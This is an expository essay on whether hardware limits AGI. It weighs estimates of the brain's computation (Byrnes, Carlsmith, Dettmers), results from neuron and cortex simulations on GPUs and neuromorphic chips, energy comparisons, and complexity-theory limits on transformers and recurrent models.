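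In June 2024 Byrnes raised his upper limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes kept his 75%, but 100 gigabytes would take five RTX 4090 cards, which have 24 gigabytes of memory each, or slower memory elsewhere in the PC. Still, most of what a person knows seems to stay inactive until something brings it to mind, which is why a hint can help someone remember. An AI that worked the same way could keep much of its knowledge in slow memory.

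### One card or a hundred

A reader of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that the card reaches its top speed only in dense matrix multiplication. A full table of the brain's connections would have at least ten times as many entries as there are synapses. If the program goes through the table 100 times a second, it needs

$$10^{15} \times 100 = 10^{17}$$

operations a second, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. The reader also argued that skipping the zeros isn't enough. An AI with one stream of experience multiplies matrices by single vectors, which takes about one byte from memory per operation, or $10^{14}$ bytes a second. One card supplies $10^{12}$, so the AI would need about 100 cards.

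Byrnes answered that the brain doesn't seem to get more thinking out of each operation than a language model does. He estimates that the tenth of the cortex that does work similar to GPT-3's uses $3 \times 10^{12}$ operations in 0.3 seconds, his guess at how long a thought takes. He puts one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 at $3 \times 10^{11}$ operations, a tenth as many. But the forward pass alone takes roughly that many. At the usual 6 operations per weight, both passes together take about $10^{12}$, or a third of his figure for the cortex. A pass that deals with one token may also accomplish much less than a thought. The comparison is too rough to show that GPT-3 needs fewer operations than the brain to do the same thinking. It does cast doubt on the idea that the brain's wiring saves operations on a huge scale, but it doesn't answer the point about memory speed.

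The difference between one GPU and 100 matters to Byrnes because he worries that no government could control an AI that runs on a home computer. It matters much less for the cost claim, because AI companies already own far more than 100 GPUs. Byrnes points out that a machine using 1,000 times as much power as a 20-watt brain would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs \$2 an hour.

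He lists several ways he could be badly wrong. The brain might avoid most of its computation through some principle that researchers never find, and they would have to make up for it with more chips. Or an AI might need to store something for every synapse, which would take 10 to 100 terabytes. Storing 100 terabytes would take about 4,200 of these cards. That would be far too expensive for a home assistant, but a large company could afford it for an AI that did the work of a great scientist.

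*Foom & Doom 1* extends the claim to training. Byrnes guesses that the algorithm he envisions, which nobody has written, could go from a random start to human level with a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4's training took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so his algorithm would need about $2 \times 10^{22}$. Ten H100s at full speed would finish in about 23 days, which is close to the couple of weeks he expects. If he is right, the world has had enough computing power for years and lacks only the algorithm. But the estimate rests on his opinions about how that algorithm would work.

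### How large a step is missing

Byrnes expects the new method to take "probably 5 to 25 years". In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that even people who think a new method is necessary shouldn't assume AGI is far away, because the timing depends on how large the missing step is. He says AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too, so the missing step may be no larger than the invention of the transformer.

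To estimate how long such a step takes, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a wait will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If $t$ years have passed since the last step of a given size, a common form of the rule gives the chance of waiting at least another $s$ years as

$$P = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so the formula gives a 25% chance of another advance that large within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within about five years. He concludes that AGI could arrive around 2030 even if language models can't reach it.

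The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for a step like the transformer, and more than 48 years for one like deep learning. The formula is a good argument against being sure that AGI is distant, but it gives no reason to expect AGI soon. The next large discovery also might not be the one AGI needs. Alexander's list of landmarks has a 43-year gap, from 1967 to 2010. He replies that AI now has far more researchers, and that AI systems will increasingly help them, so progress should be faster than the formula predicts.

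Readers of *Foom & Doom 1* had a similar debate. One saw no reason to expect a much better method within 5 or 10 years, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm. Another answered that large enough training runs have only recently become cheap. If that explains the delay, GPUs make finding a better method more likely, because they let more people test their ideas. The search may also be getting more attention. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever expects 2026 to begin a new age of research, after about five years focused on scaling.

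Alexander also assumes that a new method would run well on existing chips. ChatGPT, the first commercially successful transformer product, came five years after the transformer, and he attributes most of that delay to scaling up. He expects a new method to avoid this delay because companies already have the computing power. But a method that runs poorly on the chips they own might have to wait two or three years for a new chip, by the estimates Hooker cites, or 10 to 20 years if the chip depends on new materials.

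### Whether continual learning must come first

Some critics, citing Byrnes, think that engineers have to build continual learning in from the start and can't just add it to a language model as the next step on Alexander's list. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes imagines a transformer that watches another program learn the video game Breakout over a million steps. The transformer might learn to copy the program's play at any stage. But once its weights are fixed, it can't go on improving as the program would, because the only practical way to find out what a million updates will do is to carry them out.

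Byrnes proposes training a language model on text that contains no linear algebra, then giving it a linear algebra textbook as part of its input. He predicts that it would fail at difficult problems that go beyond the book, even if it could write itself endless notes, because it would read the notes with the same weights it had when it couldn't understand the book. Nobody has run this experiment. One reader replied that reinforcement learning might teach a model to write notes it can understand, and that AI research may need few entirely new concepts anyway.

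Even if Byrnes is right about fixed weights, a model may not need continual learning from the start. A company could train it on text and then keep changing its weights during use. Byrnes says such a system might or might not be possible and that his argument doesn't cover it. He expects continual learning to arrive as a learning algorithm written in PyTorch, the software many researchers use to train networks on GPUs. If so, the missing ingredient is a program that accelerators can run.

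The critics have a point that a new method would first need to catch up with language models if it had to learn everything from scratch. Alexander also claims that it would continue from wherever they stopped. Byrnes expects such a method to attract little money or attention until it can do things that language models can't. After that, he thinks, it would take at most about two years to reach superintelligence. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* expects a slower rise, in which early versions need perhaps 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain and companies combine them with language models. Byrnes and the reader both expect the new method to run on GPUs.

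### If the missing algorithm runs badly on GPUs

If an algorithm runs slowly on accelerators, researchers might never test it enough to find out whether it works, and the case against today's learning methods would then merge with the selection claim. How likely this is depends on how much slower the algorithm runs and how long the experiments are. Byrnes thinks that progress toward AGI depends on researchers who test small models and publish their results. If an algorithm runs 100 times slower than its rivals, a one-hour experiment takes about four days, which a patient researcher can tolerate, but a one-week experiment takes nearly two years, and hardly anyone would wait that long.

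LeCun's world models are the least exposed to this danger. Hawkins's many small models are more exposed, and so is an agent of Sutton's kind if it learns alone from a single stream. Nobody can say how exposed Byrnes's algorithm is until someone finds it. Byrnes accepts that either neurons or silicon might turn out to be far better suited to it. But he thinks the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, exists mainly to compensate for how slowly neurons send signals, so a chip would not need it.

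## What it would cost to reproduce the brain's computation on accelerators

Byrnes's claim that one gaming card could do the work of a brain is near the low end of the estimates. These run from about $10^{13}$ operations a second to $10^{21}$ and beyond, mostly because researchers disagree about what a machine has to reproduce. A single H100 would be more than enough for the lowest estimate, but $10^{21}$ would take about a million of them.

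### Copying the brain and matching it

An AI may be able to match what the brain achieves without copying how it works, and the two could require vastly different amounts of computation. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough survey of the computation required. Carlsmith wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts.

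Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks it would take to replace the steel. That number is probably enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

The computation needed to reproduce a brain depends mainly on the level of detail. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating the average behaviour of groups of neurons would take $10^{15}$ operations a second, while simulating the random behaviour of single molecules would take $10^{43}$. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most people expected the necessary level of detail to require between $10^{18}$ and $10^{25}$ operations a second. Carlsmith warns that the workshop's participants were not a random sample.

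Reproducing a brain at $10^{25}$ operations a second would take ten billion H100s, so the cost claim is true of copying a brain in that much detail, but it is true of AI in general only if nothing much simpler would work.

### How Carlsmith gets $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$

Carlsmith's main method counts the signals that pass between neurons. He reasons that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals that the cell sends out. A model can therefore leave out anything that doesn't change those signals. The calculation, which Byrnes later adapted, goes like this:

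1. The brain's $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes a second on average. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the brain couldn't afford the energy if they all did. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, an average of just 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.
2. Each spike takes 1 to 100 operations to process. In the simplest account, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a set amount, which is a single addition. The higher figure leaves room for details such as how the effect of a spike changes over about 20 milliseconds, which one researcher puts at 40 operations.

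Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives

$$10^{14} \times 0.1 \times 1 = 10^{13} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10^{15} \times 1 \times 100 = 10^{17}$$

operations a second.

The machine must also compute when each neuron fires. There are far fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation usually updates every neuron at every step, even when no spike arrives. A simple "integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, takes 5 to 13 operations per millisecond. For $10^{11}$ neurons, that is about $10^{15}$ operations a second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of ions through the cell membrane, takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond for each neuron, or roughly $10^{17}$ a second for the whole brain.

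The estimate depends heavily on the program doing no work at a synapse until a spike arrives. A program that updated every synapse every millisecond would make $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ updates a second, and each update could take several operations. Carlsmith regards skipping idle synapses as an engineering problem, but it is difficult to do on accelerators.

Carlsmith also looked at estimates based on what parts of the brain achieve. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated that the retina's job takes $10^{9}$ calculations a second and scaled this up to $10^{14}$ for the brain. Eric Drexler concluded from deep learning systems for vision, speech and translation that $10^{15}$ operations a second would be enough to match the brain. These estimates address more directly what an AI needs, but Carlsmith gives them less weight because the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain and nobody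 knows everything that the visual cortex does.

Physics provides a rough upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ takes at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of energy, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature that is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most

$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21}$$

bits a second. An erased bit isn't the same as an arithmetic operation, and Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, but he doubts that matching the brain would take more than this kind of limit allows.

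Carlsmith thinks $10^{15}$ operations a second are more likely than not to be enough, and he gives less than a 10% chance that it would take more than $10^{21}$. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ at its peak. However, he assumes that the machine has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, and that somebody has already found the right program. His figures also leave out the computation needed for training.

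### Why Dettmers came out far higher

Dettmers, who defends the exhaustion claim, estimated in 2015 that the brain does about $10^{21}$ operations a second, a million times Carlsmith's best guess. Dettmers used his estimate to argue that computers were unlikely to bring about a technological singularity this century.

Much of the difference comes from what happens inside a neuron. Neurons receive most of their input on branches called dendrites, which can produce small spikes of their own, so Dettmers treated each neuron as a small convolutional network. A Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum, has roughly 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites. He represented its dendrites by a filter of $10 \times 1000 \times 5$ numbers, where the 5 is the number of time steps. A convolution uses every number in the filter whether or not a spike has arrived, so this approach counts many operations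 that Carlsmith's method skips.

Dettmers acknowledged that simulators can model the same processes with less computation by using approximate differential equations. He chose convolution because a network made of convolutions can learn by backpropagation. He also wrote that most neurons fire 50 to 1,000 times a second, a rate that is hard to reconcile with the energy estimates that Carlsmith cites.

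Dettmers considered his figure a lower bound because it leaves out much of the cell's chemistry, including how activity switches genes on and off. But nearly all of the computation he counted is in the cerebellum. A few people are born with almost no cerebellum, and although they usually have trouble with movement and speech, many learn to talk and reason. So general intelligence probably doesn't require most of the computation he counted.

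### One neuron as a deep network

Dettmers was right that a neuron can do more than add up its inputs. To measure how much more, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, fed many patterns of incoming spikes to a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron in the cortex. They then trained artificial networks to predict the model's output to the nearest millisecond, and needed five to eight layers to do this well.

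Imitating the one cell took about 600 to 900 artificial neurons, according to *In the Spotlight*, a page from the team's research centre, ELSC. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the seven-layer version has 9.2 million trainable parameters and that a four-layer version did nearly as well.

Most of this complexity came from NMDA receptors, which let current through only if they receive a chemical signal while the voltage around them is already raised. The effect of one input therefore depends on nearby inputs. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to reproduce its behaviour.

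It is tempting to multiply this up to a whole brain. At 2 operations per parameter and 1,000 predictions a second, the larger network needs about $1.8 \times 10^{10}$ operations a second, and 86 billion copies of it would need

$$(1.8 \times 10^{10}) \times (8.6 \times 10^{10}) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{21}$$

which is close to Dettmers's figure.

But that network imitated the cell inefficiently, because it had no memory and had to reprocess the recent history of all the inputs every millisecond. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, built a recurrent model that keeps about 20 running values, which fade over time as a neuron's voltage does. It predicted the same cell's spikes to the same standard with about 53,000 parameters. A version that first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses needed only about 8,000. By the same rough calculation, using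 the smaller version would reduce the estimate for the whole brain to about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations a second.

For the same cell and required accuracy, a better-chosen program needed about 1,000 times less computing. This is a good reason not to treat the amount of computing a program needs as the amount a neuron "does".

The result also depends on how closely the network has to imitate the neuron. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes work from 2003 in which two layers were enough to predict a pyramidal neuron's output. Studies of that period tried to match the average firing rate instead of each spike, and neuroscientists still disagree about when exact timing matters. Beniaguev's and Spieler's teams imitated a computer model of a cell rather than a living one. How much of a living cell's potential complexity the brain uses is an open question.

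### A square millimetre of cortex

Researchers have measured the computing resources needed to simulate larger pieces of brain. Their standard test is a 2014 model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Its integrate-and-fire neurons have no branches.

Knight and Nowotny (2018), in *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions*, ran this model on a single NVIDIA V100. It simulated one second of activity in a little under two seconds, faster than both a CPU cluster and SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine built from many small, low-power processors. The GPUs they tested also used up to 14 times less energy than either. Simulating neurons suits a GPU fairly well because all the neurons run the same code at each step and only a few of them fire.

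SpiNNaker did badly partly because its designers had expected longer time steps and fewer connections per neuron. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* reports that each processor had to be limited to 80 neurons and that the machine had to run 20 times slower than real time. SpiNNaker used 5.9 microjoules per synaptic event (one spike arriving at one synapse), compared with 0.02 and 0.11 microjoules in earlier tests.

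Other teams soon overtook the V100. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collected the results, some of which are in the table below. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

| Year | Machine | Seconds per simulated second | Microjoules per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 12 CPU nodes | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 20 | 4.4 |
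| 2018 | One V100 GPU | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker with better software | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 2022 | 345 FPGA nodes | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2023 | One RTX 4090 GPU | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 0.048 |

The fastest machine, neuroAIx, runs the model 20 times faster than real time and over five times as fast as the RTX 4090, even though its chips are made with a much older process, so designing the hardware around the model helps. Its energy advantage is much smaller, about 35%. Senk and colleagues find that the date of a result predicts speed and energy better than the type of machine does. A neuromorphic design may be better, but so far ordinary improvements in GPUs have made up much of the difference within a few years.

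None of these simulations can think, and the test doesn't require the synapses to learn. Senk and colleagues note that the standard statistics hardly change if every synapse in a group has the same strength. A simulator can also regenerate the random connections whenever it needs them instead of storing them. These shortcuts wouldn't work for simulating a brain that has learned something, because what it knows depends on which synapses are strong.

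### From a square millimetre to a whole brain

To simulate a particular brain, a machine has to store its synapses. Suppose there are $10^{14}$ of them, each takes 1 byte, and an H100 holds 80 billion bytes. Then storing them takes

$$\frac{10^{14}}{8 \times 10^{10}} = 1{,}250 \text{ H100s.}$$

If the simulation runs at the speed of a real brain, in steps of one millisecond, and reads every synapse at every step, it has to read $10^{17}$ bytes a second. Each H100 can read $3.35 \times 10^{12}$ bytes a second, so this takes the bandwidth of about 30,000 of them. If the simulation reads only the synapses that receive a spike, and each receives one a second on average, it has to read $10^{14}$ bytes a second. That takes the bandwidth of about 30 H100s, far fewer than the 1,250 needed to store the synapses.

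The memory accesses are irregular. Knight and Nowotny explain that a GPU's memory is fast when many threads access neighbouring addresses, because the chip can combine their requests into one. A simulator can store all the synapses that leave a neuron next to each other and read them together, but each one affects a different neuron, whose voltage may be anywhere in memory or on another card. Learning makes this harder. If a synapse changes when the receiving neuron fires, the program also has to find all the synapses that enter that neuron, and these are scattered across memory.

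Scattered reading may achieve only 1% to 10% of a GPU's peak bandwidth, according to *The Dimensionality Gap* (2026), an unreviewed preprint. At those rates, the computation would need 300 to 3,000 H100s instead of 30. One byte per synapse is also optimistic, because it leaves little room to record which neuron the synapse leads to. In an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020), Knight and Nowotny write that simulations typically need at least 4 bytes per synapse. At 4 bytes, storage would require 5,000 H100s, which is expensive but well within the means of a large AI company.

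The results for the square millimetre lead to a higher estimate. The RTX 4090 processed about 3.5 billion synaptic events a second, so handling $10^{14}$ would take about 28,000 of these cards. At 0.074 microjoules per event, they would draw

$$10^{14} \times 7.4 \times 10^{-8} = 7.4 \text{ million watts}$$

compared with the brain's 20. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about \$740 an hour. With neuroAIx's energy per event, the power would still be 4.8 million watts. Both figures assume that communication costs don't grow with the size of the machine, which is unlikely. Still, they are far below an estimate in *Real-time million-synapse simulation of rat barrel cortex*, published in 2014, that a proposed simulation of the human cortex would draw about 10 billion watts on conventional supercomputers.

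Simulating neurons in more detail takes far more computation. *Fast Simulation of a Multi-Area Spiking Network Model of Macaque Cortex* notes that including their branches or chemistry could make simulating even a small part of the brain prohibitive. In 2025, a team from the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications simulated a whole mouse cortex with branching neurons on Fugaku, a supercomputer that uses CPUs. The model had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and took around 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

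A human brain has about 9,500 times as many neurons. If each neuron took the same amount of computation, simulating the brain in real time would take about 300,000 Fugakus. Each draws roughly 30 million watts, so together they would use more than twice the electricity the world generates. A program written for GPUs might do much better, but probably not by enough to make this affordable. If general intelligence requires this much biological detail, the cost claim is correct for any hardware now available.

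In 2025, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories ran a model of the whole fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 neuromorphic chips. It ran orders of magnitude faster than simulations on conventional hardware, and the advantage grew when fewer neurons were active. This result is better evidence for neuromorphic hardware than the cortical model, because the fly model's connections came from a real brain. But at the same number of synapses per chip, a human brain would need about 24 million chips.

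### The "three formal barriers"

*The Dimensionality Gap* turns such calculations into a general argument against simulating the brain on GPUs. It claims to derive three barriers:

- Brains have wiring in three dimensions but chips are flat, so signals have to squeeze through fewer paths.
- A GPU has to update a neuron's thousands of targets in batches, which takes about 1,400 times the memory bandwidth of one H100.
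- Silicon uses about 300 times as much energy per operation as the brain.

The preprint's calculation of the communication barrier mistakenly uses 660 for the sixth root of 86 billion, which is about 66. The argument also treats the machine as one flat surface, although a data centre can run cables between its chips in three dimensions.

Bandwidth is a barrier for a single GPU. The preprint estimates that closing even a 140-fold gap, which assumes that neurons are less active, would take 20 to 30 years. But a company can buy thousands of GPUs instead of waiting for one to become that fast.

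The energy figure is based on an H100 doing only $10^{13}$ operations a second. Its peak for 16-bit arithmetic is about 100 times higher, and at that speed each operation uses about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) instead of 60. The brain uses about 0.2 picojoules per synaptic event, so the gap nearly disappears for dense arithmetic. But when simulating the cortical model, the RTX 4090 used 74,000 picojoules per synaptic event, more than 10,000 times what it needs for one operation at its peak speed. Nearly all of that energy must therefore have gone to things other than useful arithmetic, such as moving data and updating neurons that weren't firing.

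The preprint's highest estimate for simulating a brain, 6 million watts, is close to the 7.4 million calculated above, so its conclusion about energy may be roughly right despite the error. It also accepts that 10,000 to a million GPUs could get past all three barriers by brute force, though it calls this impractical. It explicitly does not claim that current deep learning is on the wrong track, because language models may not need brain-like hardware. Citing it as proof that GPUs are a dead end for AI therefore overstates its claims.

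### Computing inside the memory

If moving data takes most of the energy, one remedy is to do the arithmetic where the data already are, which engineers call in-memory computing. Some of these chips use memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has previously passed through them. A memristor can store a weight as its conductance $G$, which is the inverse of its resistance. Applying a voltage $V$ produces a current $GV$, and when several memristors share a wire their currents add up:

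$$I = \sum_i G_i V_i$$

This is the weighted sum that an artificial neuron needs, and the weights never leave the memory.

In 2026, researchers reported a memristor chip that built three-dimensional models of the brain's folded surface up to 478 times faster than NVIDIA's A100. The chip didn't simulate neurons or run a general-purpose AI model. The result shows how fast a chip can be when its design suits one calculation, but it isn't evidence that memristors would simulate a whole brain or run a language model 478 times faster.

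### Comparing energy fairly

Energy per task is a better basis for comparing brains and accelerators than power draw. A brain uses 20 watts, while an H100 can draw 700 and a data centre can draw 100 million. But a data centre of that size, which draws as much power as 5 million brains, may also be answering questions from millions of people.

Suppose a language model with 200 billion weights runs at a tenth of the H100's peak speed, and that servers and cooling double the energy use. Each token takes about $4 \times 10^{11}$ operations, or roughly 6 joules. A page of 1,000 tokens then takes about 6,000 joules. A person who spends half an hour writing the page uses 36,000 joules in the brain alone:

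$$20 \text{ watts} \times 1{,}800 \text{ seconds} = 36{,}000 \text{ joules}$$

The model uses about a sixth as much energy as the brain to write a page, or nearly twice as much if it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning. The saving in the first case matters only if the model's page is as good as the person's. These figures depend on the model and on how many users share each pass, but they make it implausible that GPUs need thousands of times more energy than people for every kind of mental work.

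The difference in energy use is much larger for training. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years. Running the $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations of GPT-4's training on H100s at 40% of their peak speed would use about 19 million kilowatt-hours, with the same allowance for servers and cooling. That is about 5,500 times as much energy as the brain uses.

But the company can copy the trained model. If 5,500 copies each did as much work as one person, the training energy per worker would be about the same. The comparison also leaves out food production and the rest of the child's body, which uses several times as much energy as the brain. A child also starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, rather than with random connections, and nobody knows how much of that evolution to count as training.

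## Whether parallel hardware rules out long step-by-step computation

A machine can do a huge number of operations per second and still be slow at a task where each step needs the result of the one before. The *serial depth* of a computation is the number of steps that must be done one after another. Adding GPUs allows more work at each step but doesn't reduce the serial depth.

Transformers suit parallel chips because one pass through the network has a limited serial depth, which hardly depends on the question. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, counted the longest chain of elementary operations, such as one addition or one multiplication, in a pass through Google's Gemma 3 models. For the largest, with 27 billion weights, their upper bound for a text of $T$ tokens is

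$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

steps. The logarithm comes from attention, which has to add up $T$ numbers. A chip can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, so doubling the text takes only one more round each time. A text of 1,024 tokens gets 11,522 steps and a text of 131,072 tokens gets 11,662. The second text is 128 times longer, but the chain grows by about 1%.

If the number of sequential steps a problem needs grows as fast as the length of the text, a single pass through the network will eventually have too few. This is the most exact version of the complaint that parallel chips favour the wrong kind of computation, and theorists have worked out a good deal about which problems this limit affects.

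### Five objects and a long list of swaps

Five objects, A to E, are in a row, and someone reads out a list of swaps. Swapping positions 1 and 3 gives C B A D E. Swapping 3 and 5 then gives C B E D A, and swapping 2 and 4 gives C D E B A. The task is to work out which object is in position 1 after a thousand swaps.

A recurrent network can do this easily. Its running summary only has to record which of the 120 possible orders the objects are in. The network updates the summary after each swap, so a thousand swaps take a thousand updates, one after another.

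A computer can also get the answer faster by combining the swaps in pairs. The first two swaps together move the object in position 1 to position 5, the one in 5 to position 3, and the one in 3 to position 1. The computer can work this out without knowing which objects are there, so it can combine swaps 1 and 2, swaps 3 and 4, and so on, all at the same time, then combine the results the same way until one is left. A list of 1,024 swaps takes 10 rounds. But the number of rounds grows with the list, so a network with a fixed number of layers will have too few for a long enough list.

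Some tracking tasks have a shortcut that avoids this. If a light starts off and its switch is pressed many times, you can tell whether it ends up on by checking whether the number of presses is odd, because their order doesn't matter. The result of the swaps depends on their order, and with five or more objects nobody knows a shortcut that works in a fixed number of layers.

### The parallelism tradeoff

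Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this into a theorem about transformers. The theorem uses threshold circuits, which are networks of gates that each count how many of their inputs are on and compare the count with a set number. The class TC0 contains the yes-or-no problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. These are roughly the problems that a machine with enough processors could solve in constant time.

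One pass of a transformer can provably solve only problems in TC0. The proof's main assumption is that the numbers inside the network grow in length only in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length. A number that long can identify any position in the text but can't store the whole text. A transformer layer mostly adds, multiplies and compares numbers, and threshold circuits can do all of this in a fixed number of layers, even when there are many numbers to add. A threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers can therefore do the work of a transformer with a fixed number of layers. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to numbers far more precise than any practical chip uses, so more precise arithmetic would not remove the limit.

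The theorem puts transformers inside TC0, but nobody has proved that the swaps lie outside it. The swaps belong to NC1, a class of problems that can be solved in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the input length, as in the pairing method. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any tracking task in this class can be converted into tracking the order of five objects. A fixed-depth method for the swaps would therefore work for the whole class. Theorists widely believe that no such method exists, but this is a conjecture, written TC0 ≠ NC1, and the claim that transformers can't track the swaps depends on it.

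Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, which they call the parallelism tradeoff. If they are right, the property that lets companies train one model on thousands of GPUs also restricts what the model can compute in one pass. They mention that the restriction might help by steering training away from needlessly complicated solutions, but they have no evidence for this.

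The result applies only to exact answers on inputs of unlimited length, so a transformer may still solve every case anyone will ever give it. It also assumes that the model answers immediately, without first writing and reading any text of its own.

### How far a fixed number of layers goes

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can use a version of the pairing method, so its depth needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input's length. They calculated that 32 layers are enough for lists of up to 107 items in tasks like the swaps, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000. Each doubling of the list therefore takes roughly four more layers. Making the layers wider is a much worse solution, because the width would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the input's length.

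A network that could do the swaps may still fail to learn them. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) trained several kinds of network on a close relative of the swap task and recorded how many layers each needed to reach 90% accuracy. A one-layer recurrent network learned the task at every length, while transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer.

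The transformers also needed more layers on an easier task that is in TC0, which the theory alone doesn't explain. Either transformers can solve only part of TC0, or a fixed-depth solution exists and training doesn't find it.

### Models that only look recurrent

State-space models read a text in order and keep a running summary, as recurrent networks do, but they are easier to train in parallel. The summary $h_i$ after token $x_i$ is

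$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$$

This update is linear, meaning it only multiplies the old summary by a matrix and adds something. A chip can therefore multiply the matrices for neighbouring tokens together before it has computed the summary, just as it can combine neighbouring swaps.

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that two well-known designs, S4 and Mamba, are inside TC0 anyway. S4 uses the same matrix for every token, and Mamba uses matrices with zeros everywhere except on the diagonal. A fixed-depth circuit can multiply a long series of such matrices, and for the same reason these matrices can't represent an arbitrary series of rearrangements. In the training experiments, S4 and Mamba also needed more layers for longer sequences. But when the researchers used a full matrix that depended on the token, one layer was enough, and the computation could still run in parallel.

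The newer large-model designs DeltaNet and RWKV-7 use this idea. Their matrices are rich enough to let them solve problems outside TC0, if the usual conjectures hold. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed both designs and estimated that this adds little time on parallel hardware. The swaps are therefore a poor example of something that GPUs rule out. A fixed-depth transformer that answers at once fails at them, but a different network can learn them and still use the same chips well.

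Traditional recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function at every step, which makes them more powerful but harder to run in parallel. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues tested whether models could tell if two points in a graph were connected, and only the nonlinear networks did well. Ignoring constant factors, they put the parallel depth of a transformer or a linear model at around 16 to 20 for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, and that of a nonlinear network at 256 to 400. The gap is even larger if the nonlinear network can store very precise numbers. So there is probably a tradeoff between power and parallelism, though it begins at a higher level of power than it seemed to in 2022.

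Engineers have also found a way to train nonlinear networks in parallel. *ParaRNN* (2025) treats all the running summaries as unknowns in one large set of equations. The program guesses every summary at once, measures how far each guess is from what the previous one implies, and corrects them all together by solving a linear problem that suits parallel chips. It repeats the correction until the guesses are consistent. This saves time only if a few rounds are enough. For a problem with no parallel shortcut, the number of rounds would presumably have to grow with the length of the text.

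### Writing out the steps

A language model can also get past the limit by writing down its intermediate steps. In one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. When the model writes a token and reads it back, the token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, and the next pass can build on it. In the swap task, the model can write the new order after each swap. Each line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so a network of fixed depth can easily compute it.

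Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. They compared transformers with Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which read and write symbols on a tape. For an input of length $n$, they proved two things:

- A transformer that writes $t$ tokens before it answers can solve any problem that a Turing machine solves in $t$ steps. Each token records one step of the machine, and attention looks up what the machine last wrote at the current place on the tape.
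- A Turing machine can solve anything that such a transformer solves, in about $t^2 + n^2$ steps.

If $t$ is a fixed power of $n$, the Turing machine's time is also bounded by a fixed power of $n$, so transformers with this many written steps solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. They can already do the swaps if $t$ is proportional to $n$, but they gain little if $t$ grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

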